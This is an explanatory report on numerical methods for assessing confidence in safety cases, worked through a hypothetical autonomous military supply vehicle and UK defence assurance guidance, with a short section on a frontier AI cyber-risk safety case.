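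To keep doubt in the top claim to 1% by this method, the assessor can allow each of ten subclaims only 0.1% doubt. With 100 subclaims, the limit falls to 0.01% each. The supply vehicle needed about 46,000 failure-free encounters to reach 99% confidence in a single claim, so few assessors could defend 99.9% confidence in each of ten.

When any one of several lines of evidence would be enough to establish a claim, the assessor can multiply the doubts about them if those doubts are independent, or rely on the strongest line if they may overlap. A diagram may show one parent claim with several boxes underneath both in this case and when the claim needs every box to hold, so the assessor cannot choose the right calculation from the diagram's shape alone.

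### Several methods on one small argument

The supply vehicle stops for a person only if two subclaims are both true, that the network detects the person in time and that the brakes then work. Either the track trials or the simulation, if sound, would be enough to establish the first subclaim. Suppose the assessor gives the trials a 90% chance of being sound and the simulation an 80% chance, and has 95% confidence in the brakes.

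**Bayesian networks.** The trials and the simulation use the same scenario list. The assessor can add the list to a Bayesian network and assign a 5% chance that it omits something important, which would make both lines of evidence unsound. If nothing else links the two lines, confidence in detection is 94.2%, compared with 98% if they were fully independent.

The network's results can be wrong if its builder overlooks a link. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that software can't derive a useful network from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't show how the subclaims depend on each other. Networks can also require many probabilities, up to 1,024 for a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no factors, unless the assessor adopts a simplifying rule.

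**Dempster-Shafer theory.** A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these situations. The assessor divides a total belief of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either". For the track trials, the assessor assigns 0.9 to "true", 0.1 to "could be either" and nothing to "false", because an unsound trial is not evidence that the network misses people. For the simulation, the assessor assigns 0.8 to "true" and 0.2 to "could be either".

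Dempster's rule for combining independent sources multiplies the uncommitted parts, which leaves 0.02 uncommitted, so belief in detection is 98%. The rule is less convincing when sources disagree, because it discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule assigns 100% belief to the tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

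**Subjective logic.** Audun Jøsang's subjective logic also separates ignorance from disbelief. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a starting probability for use where evidence is missing. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

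In subjective logic, a belief of 90% with no disbelief corresponds to 18 favourable observations, and 80% corresponds to eight. Pooling the trials and the simulation gives 26 observations, or 93% belief in detection. Dempster's rule gives 98% because it treats each line of evidence as enough to settle the claim if sound, whereas pooling treats both as samples of the same kind.

The assessor also has to be clear about which claim the observations support. The track trials had 4,602 successes and no failures, which these formulas convert to 99.96% belief that the vehicle will stop on a given encounter. But the same trials gave only 37% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 encounters.

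The methods give these results for the small argument:

| Method | Confidence in detection | Confidence that the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adding doubts, whatever the overlap between trials and simulation | at least 90% | at least 85% |
| Bayesian network with the shared scenario list | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Subjective logic, pooling the observations | 93% | 92% |
| Dempster's rule, with the brakes independent | 98% | 93% |

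### Extending subjective logic to a whole argument

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign a subjective-logic calculation to each kind of link in an argument diagram. Once an assessor has identified the links and supplied opinions about the evidence, confidence in the top claim can be calculated step by step. One operation combines subclaims that are all needed, another combines alternatives that each suffice, and a third pools several sources on the same claim.

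Each link also has two opinions attached, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. An ordinary diagram shows a link as just an arrow, so readers can easily assume that the link is certain.

Herd and colleagues try this on a small example in which each link gives 95% belief in its conclusion if its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is 86%, and the other 14% is uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, the result is 74% belief, 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty. With no evidence, the result is 100% uncertainty, so a reader can distinguish an untested system from one that has done badly in tests.

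Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their operations assume independent evidence, and that real projects often violate this assumption by using the same data or AI model for several measurements. The supply vehicle's shared scenario list violates it in the same way. Herd and colleagues leave such dependence to future work, along with the problem of getting all the opinions from experts.

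### A formula for each kind of step

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout a safety case. In their December 2025 report they withdrew this as general advice, because confidence falls at every level and is always very low at the top, almost regardless of what the argument is. Under their new method, the assessor first decides why a step has several subclaims and then chooses a formula. They illustrate the choice with three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

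| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, with unknown links | Add the doubts | at least 55% |
| All needed and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply 90% by the later confidences, given earlier success (89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
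| Each supports the same claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore matter far more than a few percentage points of confidence in a subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas when nobody knows how the subclaims are related, and investigating further if the results differ much.

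The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in a side-claim, which states when the step is valid. As with the claim about unreachable code, doubt about overlap between lines of evidence then lowers the calculated confidence too much.

The weighted average has the opposite problem. Bloomfield and Rushby use it where subclaims cover different hazards, components or operating conditions. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%.

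This kind of average is correct for a claim about a single occasion on which exactly one of the three situations arises. But if the parent claim is that the designers have dealt with every hazard, all three subclaims must be true. It is inconsistent to be 90.5% confident that all three are true while being only 80% confident in one of them. The doubts in the three subclaims add up to 35%, which supports a confidence of at least 65% in the parent claim. Many safety claims require every subclaim to be true, so an assessor should check whether the parent claim does before averaging.

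### Testing the methods with awkward examples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

Most of the inventors had supported their method with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reproduced each example where they could, then changed some of the inputs to look for an implausible answer. They kept as close as possible to the inventors' own rules and weights so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

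In one kind of counterexample, strong subclaims hide a weak one. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards, with 95% confidence that each of the first 19 is controlled and 5% confidence that the last one is. The simple average is 90.5%, even though the system almost certainly has an uncontrolled hazard.

Averaging the confidence in each subclaim gives a result that depends on how the writer divides the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the writer splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% even though there is no new evidence.

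One example is a method based on Bayesian networks. Its inventors had used it to calculate about 89.5% confidence in a system's safety, assuming 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.01%, which makes it almost certain that the list omits a hazard. The calculated confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence in favour of the methods and found very little. In an experiment on one method, 31 master's students assessed arguments twice. Their answers differed from the formula's by about as much as from their own earlier answers, which is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the formula's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. The other eight neither agreed nor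 disagreed, and nobody had measured whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't affect their method. The arithmetic supports them in the case of the incomplete hazard list. Completeness is a side-claim, so the method multiplies by the confidence in it, and confidence in safety falls to 0.009%. They would also have rejected the argument before calculating anything, since nobody could accept a side-claim with 0.01% confidence.

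They give the same reply about the one weak subclaim among 20, but here only the reviewers guard against it. If reviewers accept one subclaim at 80% alongside 19 at 99%, the simple average is still 98%. Adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences would expose the weakness, as would Herd and colleagues' operation for subclaims that are all needed.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with the ten smaller claims contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and each smaller claim would normally have less support. Their own weights are a better answer, because if the original subclaim carried half the risk, its ten parts must share that half, and the average stays at 72.5%.

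A method that passes these tests could still give wrong answers elsewhere. Checking whether arguments rated at 95% are right about 95% of the time would require many completed safety cases and a reliable way to learn which top claims were true.

### Sound arguments first, numbers second

Assurance 2.0, the wider approach that includes Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations, mainly requires a logically sound argument and doesn't base the decision on a calculated figure. At every step, the subclaims and the side-claim must guarantee the parent claim, and reviewers must have good reasons to believe each of them. If the subclaims only suggest that the parent claim is true, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the step is wrong or lacks a subclaim, and the gap could hide a safety flaw.

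People then look for specific doubts, called defeaters, and the team must answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt. The work can stop once the case is "indefeasible", meaning no credible new information would change the decision.

For each remaining doubt, the team considers how likely it is to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the consequences could be. Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but 100 might not.

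Probability can support the assessment of a safety case, but the slides for *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describe a set of tools for Assurance 2.0, rule out using probabilistic doubt for overall decisions. The tools colour each part of an argument by how much doubt it contains, so that assessors can find the weak parts. Engineers can also use the figures to decide where less evidence is enough for a less dangerous system.

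This approach suits unfamiliar systems, because a precise figure can distract people from a problem that nobody has quantified. Before the Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986, engineers worried about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can also mislead, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

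Judging each step only as true or false can also hide how doubt accumulates. If a case needs twenty claims, reviewers could accept each one at 99% confidence and still be left with 18% doubt about the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a purely logical assessment gives reviewers no way to discuss a claim that is true but less certain than the others, which is one reason they keep numerical confidence estimates.

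They also describe a way to connect confidence with risk:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the army is 95% confident in the argument that the supply vehicle fails only once in 10,000 encounters. If the argument is wrong, the vehicle might fail once in 100. The overall risk is then about one failure in 1,700 encounters, nearly six times the target, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving that chance would reduce the risk to about one in 2,900. A simple backup that limited the worst case to one failure in 1,000 would reduce the risk to about one in 6,900, so the army might do better to spend its money on the backup than on more evidence.

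### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber of the University of Victoria interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, with room for follow-up, and two analysts labelled the transcripts separately, then compared their labels. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance and came from industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail.

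All 19 participants had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. One participant's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it first looked for reasons to doubt them. It found about 25 new problems, roughly a dozen of which were hard to fix. But participants found it difficult to know when to stop looking. Indefeasibility is meant to provide a stopping point, but someone still has to judge that no credible doubt remains.

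Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. Some doubted that the methods work, and others thought that experts could not supply reliable inputs. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Participants also asked how to interpret a result of 0.82 and what to do if two assessors chose different inputs.

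The calculation can take a lot of work. One recent Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim or item of evidence at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A real case with about 500 elements would therefore need between 1,500 and 2,000 judgements.

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their professional contacts, and 13 of the 19 were in North America, so the percentages may not apply to the whole profession. None of the 13 critics reported using a numerical method on a real system. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners distrust these methods, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work. Only six participants said they had used any kind of confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. Participants more often used these assessments to communicate with others involved in the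 project.

### A safety case for a frontier AI model

In February 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce applied Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Their paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, started from a published template for arguing that a model can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The top claim was that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rested on the subclaims that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

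Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a fragment of the case with only seven components, all of them necessary. For 95% confidence in the top claim, each component needed 99.3% confidence, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. They expected this to be very hard, especially for claims about future events, and harder still for a complete case. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim might help, as might a claim that states an acceptable probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

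When a safety case depends on the likelihood of future events, an established way to estimate it is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models so that outsiders could repeat the process and read the reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to check, but they can still be wrong, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake.

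One part of the case concerned what would happen if the top claim stopped being true. The developer would have to take the model out of service within a week, which required three things:

- monitoring that detects every new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence);
- a revised safety case within five days of detection (81%);
- removal of the model within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%).

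Multiplying these figures gives 22%, while adding the doubts leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example and concluded that 22% is exactly right, because each step starts only after the previous one has succeeded and the estimates already account for this.

Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to establish numerical confidence overall, but thought that estimating it could improve a safety case. The 22% total should not be taken as precise, but the figures behind it may help the developer decide what to work on first. Raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would bring the total to 41%, whereas a perfect process for revising the safety case would bring it only to 27%.

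## How is a high-assurance case built for an autonomous military system?

Autonomous military systems need safety cases, as other military systems do, but British guidance on writing them is scattered. The Ministry of Defence sets overall policy, its air and maritime regulators have issued their own guidance, and safety researchers have published templates for the argument. A project team has to combine these, then decide what to do if the evidence is still too weak.

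### What the guidance asks for

The overall policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It covers robotic and autonomous systems as well as purely digital ones, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists the policy's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

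An engineer can't work out how many trials to run from a principle such as reliability. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying the directive. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the Ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

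Two sets of templates deal with the structure of the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* at the consultancy Adelard, with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research arm. Their templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Evidence for the sensor comes from real and simulated trials and from how engineers developed and checked it. The monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. An environmental guard might stop the supply vehicle when snow begins to fall.

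Bloomfield and colleagues also list defeaters for a team to answer, and they held two workshops with defence officials and outside experts to find more. They describe the templates as scaffolding, so the user still has to decide how much evidence is proportionate to the risk.

The University of York's templates put more emphasis on where the system will operate. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the overall claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, into two parts. Inside a defined operating context, the team identifies hazardous scenarios, specifies how the system must behave to control them, and shows that the design meets the specification. Outside that context, the team must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and minimises risk once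 outside.

In this scheme, the description of the operating context and the list of hazardous scenarios each need their own argument and evidence. If the supply vehicle's developer stated that the vehicle will work on unpaved tracks in summer, the developer would have to show why that description covers everything that matters, which might lead someone to ask about nets.

Hawkins and colleagues leave each project to define "sufficiently safe" by setting its own criteria for acceptable risk. They also do not cover safety work after the system enters service, or the extra risks when several autonomous systems work together. An army with a fleet of autonomous supply vehicles would need to address both.

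For components built with machine learning, York has a companion guide called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers who follow it collect evidence about the component's safety requirements, its training data, the training itself, tests of the trained model and its installation in the larger system. For the supply vehicle's network, this would include evidence that the training images show enough people in enough different postures. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes AMLAS as useful but not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance.

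Under the Military Aviation Authority's guidance for aircraft, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a team must set performance targets for each AI component and show that the component meets them, with confidence "commensurate with the Risk associated with failure". If the component replaces a person or conventional software, the old target may still apply. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk to other people's lives, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use.

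The Military Aviation Authority has no separate grade for novelty, but it recommends cautious designs for early uses of machine learning. The model should stay fixed after training and work only in defined conditions, and monitors built by conventional methods should limit what the whole system can do. Systems that keep adapting in service would be much harder to certify. The regulator also warns that nobody can test an AI component in every foreseeable condition, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance", so a developer needs evidence about how it built the component even if it has run many trials.

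The maritime guidance comes closest to the three factors in the 2007 defence standard. Under the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), officials consider a vessel's size, speed and role, who it might meet, how complex its mission is and how novel or experimental it is. They expect more evidence the more autonomous the vessel is and the further it is from its operator. A boat that someone steers remotely within sight needs less evidence than one that navigates by itself beyond the horizon.

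The officials then put the vessel in a high, medium or low risk category. High and medium risk vessels require certification against key hazards. The category can change if the navy uses the vessel differently. Where a rule for crewed ships can't apply directly, the Ministry of Defence requires the uncrewed vessel to meet the rule's intent at least as well as a crewed one would.

Engineers of civilian systems have also begun to set evidence requirements by how novel a technology is. Barker and colleagues describe one such scheme, from the technical report on functional safety and AI that ISO and IEC published in 2024. Engineers can assure a Class 1 technology under existing safety standards, but a Class 2 technology needs additional methods. The required rigour rises with the class, the AI's degree of control and the safety target. The supply vehicle's network would probably be in Class 2,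 because Barker and colleagues give machine-learning perception as an example of that class.

### Learned behaviour in the 2023 defence standard

Contractors normally trace each safety requirement down to the part of the system that implements it and up to the hazard that made it necessary. Machine learning can prevent this tracing, in which case the 2023 issue of Defence Standard 00-056 requires another argument that the requirement has been met. The Ministry of Defence still expects the contractor to preserve the intent of the requirement, explain its approach in the safety management plan, and maintain a valid hazard log, the running record of hazards and their controls.

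Suppose the supply vehicle must detect a person lying on the track from 15 metres away. No line of code does this, so the developer could instead trace the requirement to a set of training images of people lying down, a separate set of test images, and trials with dummies on the ground. These links show that the developer addressed the requirement, but not what the network learned. It might have learned to respond to boots, so the test images should include people whose feet are hidden.

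The Ministry of Defence recognises that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. Each time, someone has to analyse the behaviour and decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence to the safety case.

The supply vehicle might, for example, steer around a person sitting beside the track instead of stopping. If the recordings show that the network had classified the person as a bush, the vehicle was safe only because there was room to pass, even if the manoeuvre looked intelligent to an observer. A team under pressure will be tempted to treat every surprise as part of the design. To resist this, it can write down before the trials which behaviours would count against the claim.

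Surprises are harder to find once nobody is following the vehicle. The Ministry of Defence notes that when a system operates remotely, it may not be obvious whether or where an incident has occurred, and it calls automated logging a vital tool. But if the network fails to detect a person, a log of its detections will not show the failure. The vehicle would need a separate way to record a collision, such as a switch in the bumper.

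The current standard discusses machine learning and unexpected behaviour, but only in notes rather than mandatory clauses. Barker and colleagues' claim that it does not address AI is therefore too strong.

### Assembling the case for the supply vehicle

The claim is still that the supply vehicle fails to stop on at most one encounter in 10,000. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident from design analysis, before the track trials, that the vehicle fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, and the developer has since extended the trials from 4,602 encounters to about 26,600, all without a failure. The conservative method then gives 99% confidence in the claim. The 90% is generous for a neural network, and every later figure depends on it.

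The 99% holds only if the trials represented real use. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that they didn't, perhaps because soldiers in the field do things that no one staged on the track. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues have a place for this step, in which the writer lists doubts that the first calculation left out and derives a lower confidence. They call the method of calculation "very much a research topic". A simple and cautious one is to assume that unrepresentative trials leave no support for the claim:

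95% × 99% = 94.05%

The remaining doubt is 5.95%, which leaves confidence at 94.05%. This figure is safer than the total of about 98.5% that the assessor could reach by arguing that the design analysis would still provide 90% confidence if the trials were unrepresentative. A team that forgot about netting on the track may well have forgotten it in the analysis too. Further trials on the same track could not raise confidence above 95%.

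The army therefore adds a supervised field record, in which a soldier follows each vehicle on ordinary supply runs. The record is misleading if it looks favourable even though the vehicle misses its target. The assessor puts the chance of this at 10%. If it is still 10% in the cases where the analysis and trials have misled everyone, the two lines of evidence are independent, and the doubt falls to 10% of 5.95%. If the field record misleads in 40% of those cases, the doubt falls only to 40% of 5.95%:

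| Evidence | Doubt about the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and track trials, assuming the trials were representative | 1% | 99% |
| The same, with a 5% chance that they were not | 5.95% | 94% |
| Field record added, misleading in 40% of the cases where the first line is | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Field record added, independent of the first line | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Calculated with Bayes' theorem, the last two doubts would be slightly higher, at about 2.5% and 0.63%, even if a vehicle that met its target were certain to produce a good record.

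If the army wants 99% confidence, it can accept the case in the last row but not the one above it. The field record is equally good in both, so the decision depends on how often that record would share the first line's mistakes, which has to be less than about 17% of the time. Experts may not be able to estimate this figure precisely, but they can discuss whether it is likely to be above or below 17%. The army can also try to reduce it, for example by choosing units that had no part in the trials and letting them use the vehicle as they like.

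The army also needs a long enough record to justify the 10%. If a vehicle fails to detect anyone under a net, and meets such a person once in 500 encounters, it has a 10% chance of completing about 1,150 encounters without a failure. One vehicle could complete that many in under eight months. But a vehicle that fails just over once in 10,000 encounters has a 10% chance of completing 23,000 without a failure, and that many would take the whole fleet about 14 months.

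Most of the 5.95% comes from the possibility that the trials missed something important. If whatever they missed is as common as nets, the shorter record might remove much of the doubt. But if it affects only one encounter in 5,000, the army would need a record of about 11,500 encounters.

The soldiers' interventions complicate both records. At the rate seen in the first 900 encounters, soldiers would press the stop button about 50 times in 23,000 encounters, and somebody would have to reconstruct each case to judge whether the system would otherwise have hit someone. If it would have done so in five of them, its failure rate would be more than twice the target. The field record's value therefore depends heavily on the quality of those reconstructions.

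### Why the design analysis counts only once

The assessor has already used the design analysis to set the starting confidence of 90%, so listing it as a third line of evidence would count it twice. The developer may still want to list it, because it is substantial and differs from both the trials and the field record. But treating it as a new line with 10% doubt would cut the final doubt from 0.6% to 0.06% without any new information.

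If outside reviewers examined the training images after the trials and found no important gaps, their findings could count as new evidence. The assessor could ask how likely the reviewers were to find a gap if there was one. The developer can also use the original analysis to support a different claim in the safety case, such as that the vehicle stops when a camera fails, because this would not count the analysis twice towards the same claim.

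### When the evidence falls short

A system can operate despite a shortfall in evidence, but the Ministry of Defence requires the safety case report to explain why operating it is reasonable and how to reduce the remaining risk. If the contractor can't explain this, it should take the problem to the Ministry.

One option is to reduce how often the system has to work. The original 4,602 track trials gave 99% confidence that the supply vehicle fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, which is ten times the target rate. The fleet has 20,000 encounters a year on open tracks, so this rate would mean 20 failures a year. If the army closed the tracks to people on foot and encounters fell to 2,000 a year, the same rate would mean two failures a year, the number the army would have accepted on open tracks.

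The calculation assumes that the remaining encounters are no harder than the others. They may be harder, because the people still on a closed track could include civilians who are hiding or soldiers lost in the dark.

The army can also limit the vehicle to places and conditions that resemble those in the trials. If it kept the vehicle away from snow and from units that use nets, the assessor might reduce the 5% doubt about the trials to 2%. Confidence from the first line of evidence would then rise from 94% to 97% without another trial, because the claim would cover fewer situations.

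A lower speed makes the vehicle safer in a different way. At half the speed, it needs roughly a quarter of the distance to brake, people have more time to move, and a collision does less harm. The Ministry of Defence ranks engineering controls above administrative ones, so it would prefer the army to limit speed with a mechanical governor rather than an order to drive slowly.

Every operating limit depends on somebody or something noticing when the vehicle is about to break it. Satellite positioning can keep the vehicle on approved tracks if nobody is jamming the signal, but it can't detect that a unit beside the track has started using nets. The contractor therefore has to tell commanders what the limits are. The Ministry of Defence's document for this is the command summary, which sets out the assumptions and limitations for safe use.

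Supervision can make up for weak evidence if the supervisor has time to act. A soldier who catches nine out of ten of the vehicle's mistakes would turn one failure in 1,000 encounters into one collision in 10,000. But the soldier may also miss a person under a net at dusk, when the network is most likely to fail. And a soldier who has followed the vehicle for six months without seeing it make a mistake will probably pay less attention than on the first day.

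A supervisor can also intervene wrongly. In June 2018 a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone that can land automatically, touched down too far along a runway in west Wales. It did not detect that it had landed, so it began to climb away for another attempt. An operator who saw it crossing the grass cut the engine, but the drone was already back in the air and crashed into a tree, without hurting anyone.

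Watchkeeper is one of the few military systems of this kind with much public safety evidence, because the Defence Safety Authority published its inquiries into several crashes. Those inquiries concern an automated aircraft with conventional software, so they provide little evidence about learned behaviour. Safety cases themselves are usually harder to access. Under the 2023 standard, a contractor may not have to deliver the full case even to the Ministry of Defence unless the contract requires it.

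### Deploying in stages

Barker and colleagues report that most of the autonomous vessels tested so far relied on individually written safety arguments and worked within narrow limits. They expect most vessels in the near future to switch between autonomy and human control, even during a single voyage, and recommend widening the limits gradually as assurance improves. For the supply vehicle, a staged plan might look like this:

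| Stage | How the army uses the vehicle | What it needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On tracks closed to people on foot, at walking pace | Proof that the logs and bumper switch record every staged collision |
| 2 | On open tracks, a few vehicles, each with a soldier following | 1,150 encounters without a failure, and an explanation of every button press |
| 3 | On open tracks, the whole fleet, still with soldiers following | 23,000 encounters without a failure |
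| 4 | On open tracks without soldiers, in places and seasons that the record covers | Continued monitoring, with a rule for returning to stage 3 |

The second stage is necessary because keeping the vehicles on closed tracks protects people but can also slow down learning. The fleet would have only 2,000 encounters a year there, so 23,000 would take more than 11 years. The army has to let the vehicle encounter people to find out how it behaves around them, and the soldiers who follow it make that acceptable.

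The developer should agree on the conditions for each stage before the first begins. If the army decides afterwards how good the record must be, it will probably accept whatever record it has. The plan also needs a rule for how much of the record still counts if engineers retrain the network between stages.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues conclude in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that some autonomous systems will never be certifiable, and they recommend first asking whether the job needs autonomy at all. They draw on the Royal Navy's experience and 20 interviews with people from the Ministry and industry. For the supply vehicle, having uncrewed trucks follow one with a driver might remove the need for most of the drivers while keeping a person to watch the track.

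The interviewees agreed that autonomy should be adjustable by degrees. Some developers of autonomous ships and cars had assumed that nobody would need manual control and left out the equipment for it. They had to add it later or abandon their trials. A developer that wants to deploy in stages therefore has to design for the early stages, even if it hopes to leave them quickly.

### The objection from urgency

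Soldiers may reply that an army at war can't wait 14 months for a field record. Crewed trucks hit mines and drive into ambushes, so people die every month the army goes without the supply vehicle. A safety case that covers only the danger from the new vehicle leaves out the people the vehicle would save.

This is a good objection, and the army can answer it by including both risks in the same calculation. Suppose crewed trucks lose six people a year on these tracks, and every failure of the supply vehicle to stop would do as much harm as one of those losses. As in the earlier risk calculation, assume the vehicle fails at its target rate if the claim is true and once in 100 encounters if it is false. The expected number of failures a year is then:

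| Evidence so far | Doubt | Open tracks | Tracks closed to people on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and track trials | 5.95% | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Field record that shares some mistakes | 2.4% | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Independent field record | 0.6% | 3.2 | 0.3 |

On open tracks, the supply vehicle would be worse than crewed trucks until the army had a largely independent field record. Deploying it before then would lead to more deaths, even though the vehicle is probably very safe, because most of the expected harm comes from the small chance that it is dangerous. On closed tracks, it would be better than crewed trucks straight away. When the need is urgent, the army may therefore do better to restrict the vehicle to closed tracks than to lower the standard of evidence.

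Expected casualty totals also don't show who is at risk. The drivers are soldiers, while the people on foot may be local civilians who gain nothing from the supply run. The army might reasonably reject a system that would spare six drivers but harm five villagers.

Spayne and colleagues explain that if British commanders still need to use a system that doesn't meet the rules, senior officers called duty holders can approve departures from them for military gain. Commanding officers manage minor risks themselves and refer major ones upwards. The more severe the risk, the more senior the officer who has to accept it. In an emergency, a commanding officer can break a rule without asking and answer for it later.

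This procedure lets an army act quickly without overstating the evidence. It works only if the officer is told honestly how much doubt remains. If the contractor reports 99% confidence but leaves out the 5% chance that the trials were unrepresentative, the officer cannot weigh the risk against the military benefit.

Autonomous systems also fall into a gap between two safety checks. One set of officials checks that equipment is safe to operate, and another checks that people are trained to operate it safely. Neither is equipped to examine a neural network's training data. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a handgun. Engineers certify the gun and instructors train the soldier, but if software in the gun decides when to fire, neither check covers that decision. The paper proposes a third kind of certificate, stating that a system is "safe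 to operate itself safely".

### The objection from change

Battlefield conditions also change faster than safety cases. The army may have to move the supply vehicles to another country at short notice, and the enemy will study how the vehicles behave. A developer that retrains the network every month to keep up will never collect 23,000 encounters with a single version, because the fleet has fewer than 1,700 encounters a month.

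The developer can respond by separating the parts that change often from the parts that protect people. Engineers might retrain the network every month but leave the speed governor and a simple obstacle radar alone. The evidence about the governor and radar would still be valid after each update, and the safety case could depend mostly on those two parts. This follows the Military Aviation Authority's advice to limit the system's behaviour with conventional monitors. Separating the parts helps less when the environment changes, because a radar that works well on bare tracks may perform badly in tall grass.

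Fast updates are compatible with the defence standard. The Ministry of Defence suggests that automating their safe installation could help modern systems keep pace. The contractor must also, as far as reasonably practicable, make it possible to restore the previous version. If a retrained network starts failing to detect people at dusk, the army can restore the old one that evening, as long as the problem appears in the logs.

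Trials estimate how often the vehicle fails in encounters that arise by chance, but an enemy can also create encounters deliberately. An enemy who knows that the vehicle stops for anything shaped like a person can use a row of dummies to halt a convoy under fire. Soldiers will then want to switch off the emergency stop, and they may find a way even if the developer hasn't provided one. The developer could include an override that works for a few minutes, limits the vehicle to walking pace and records each use. The safety case could then cover the override, and the command summary could include how much risk it adds.
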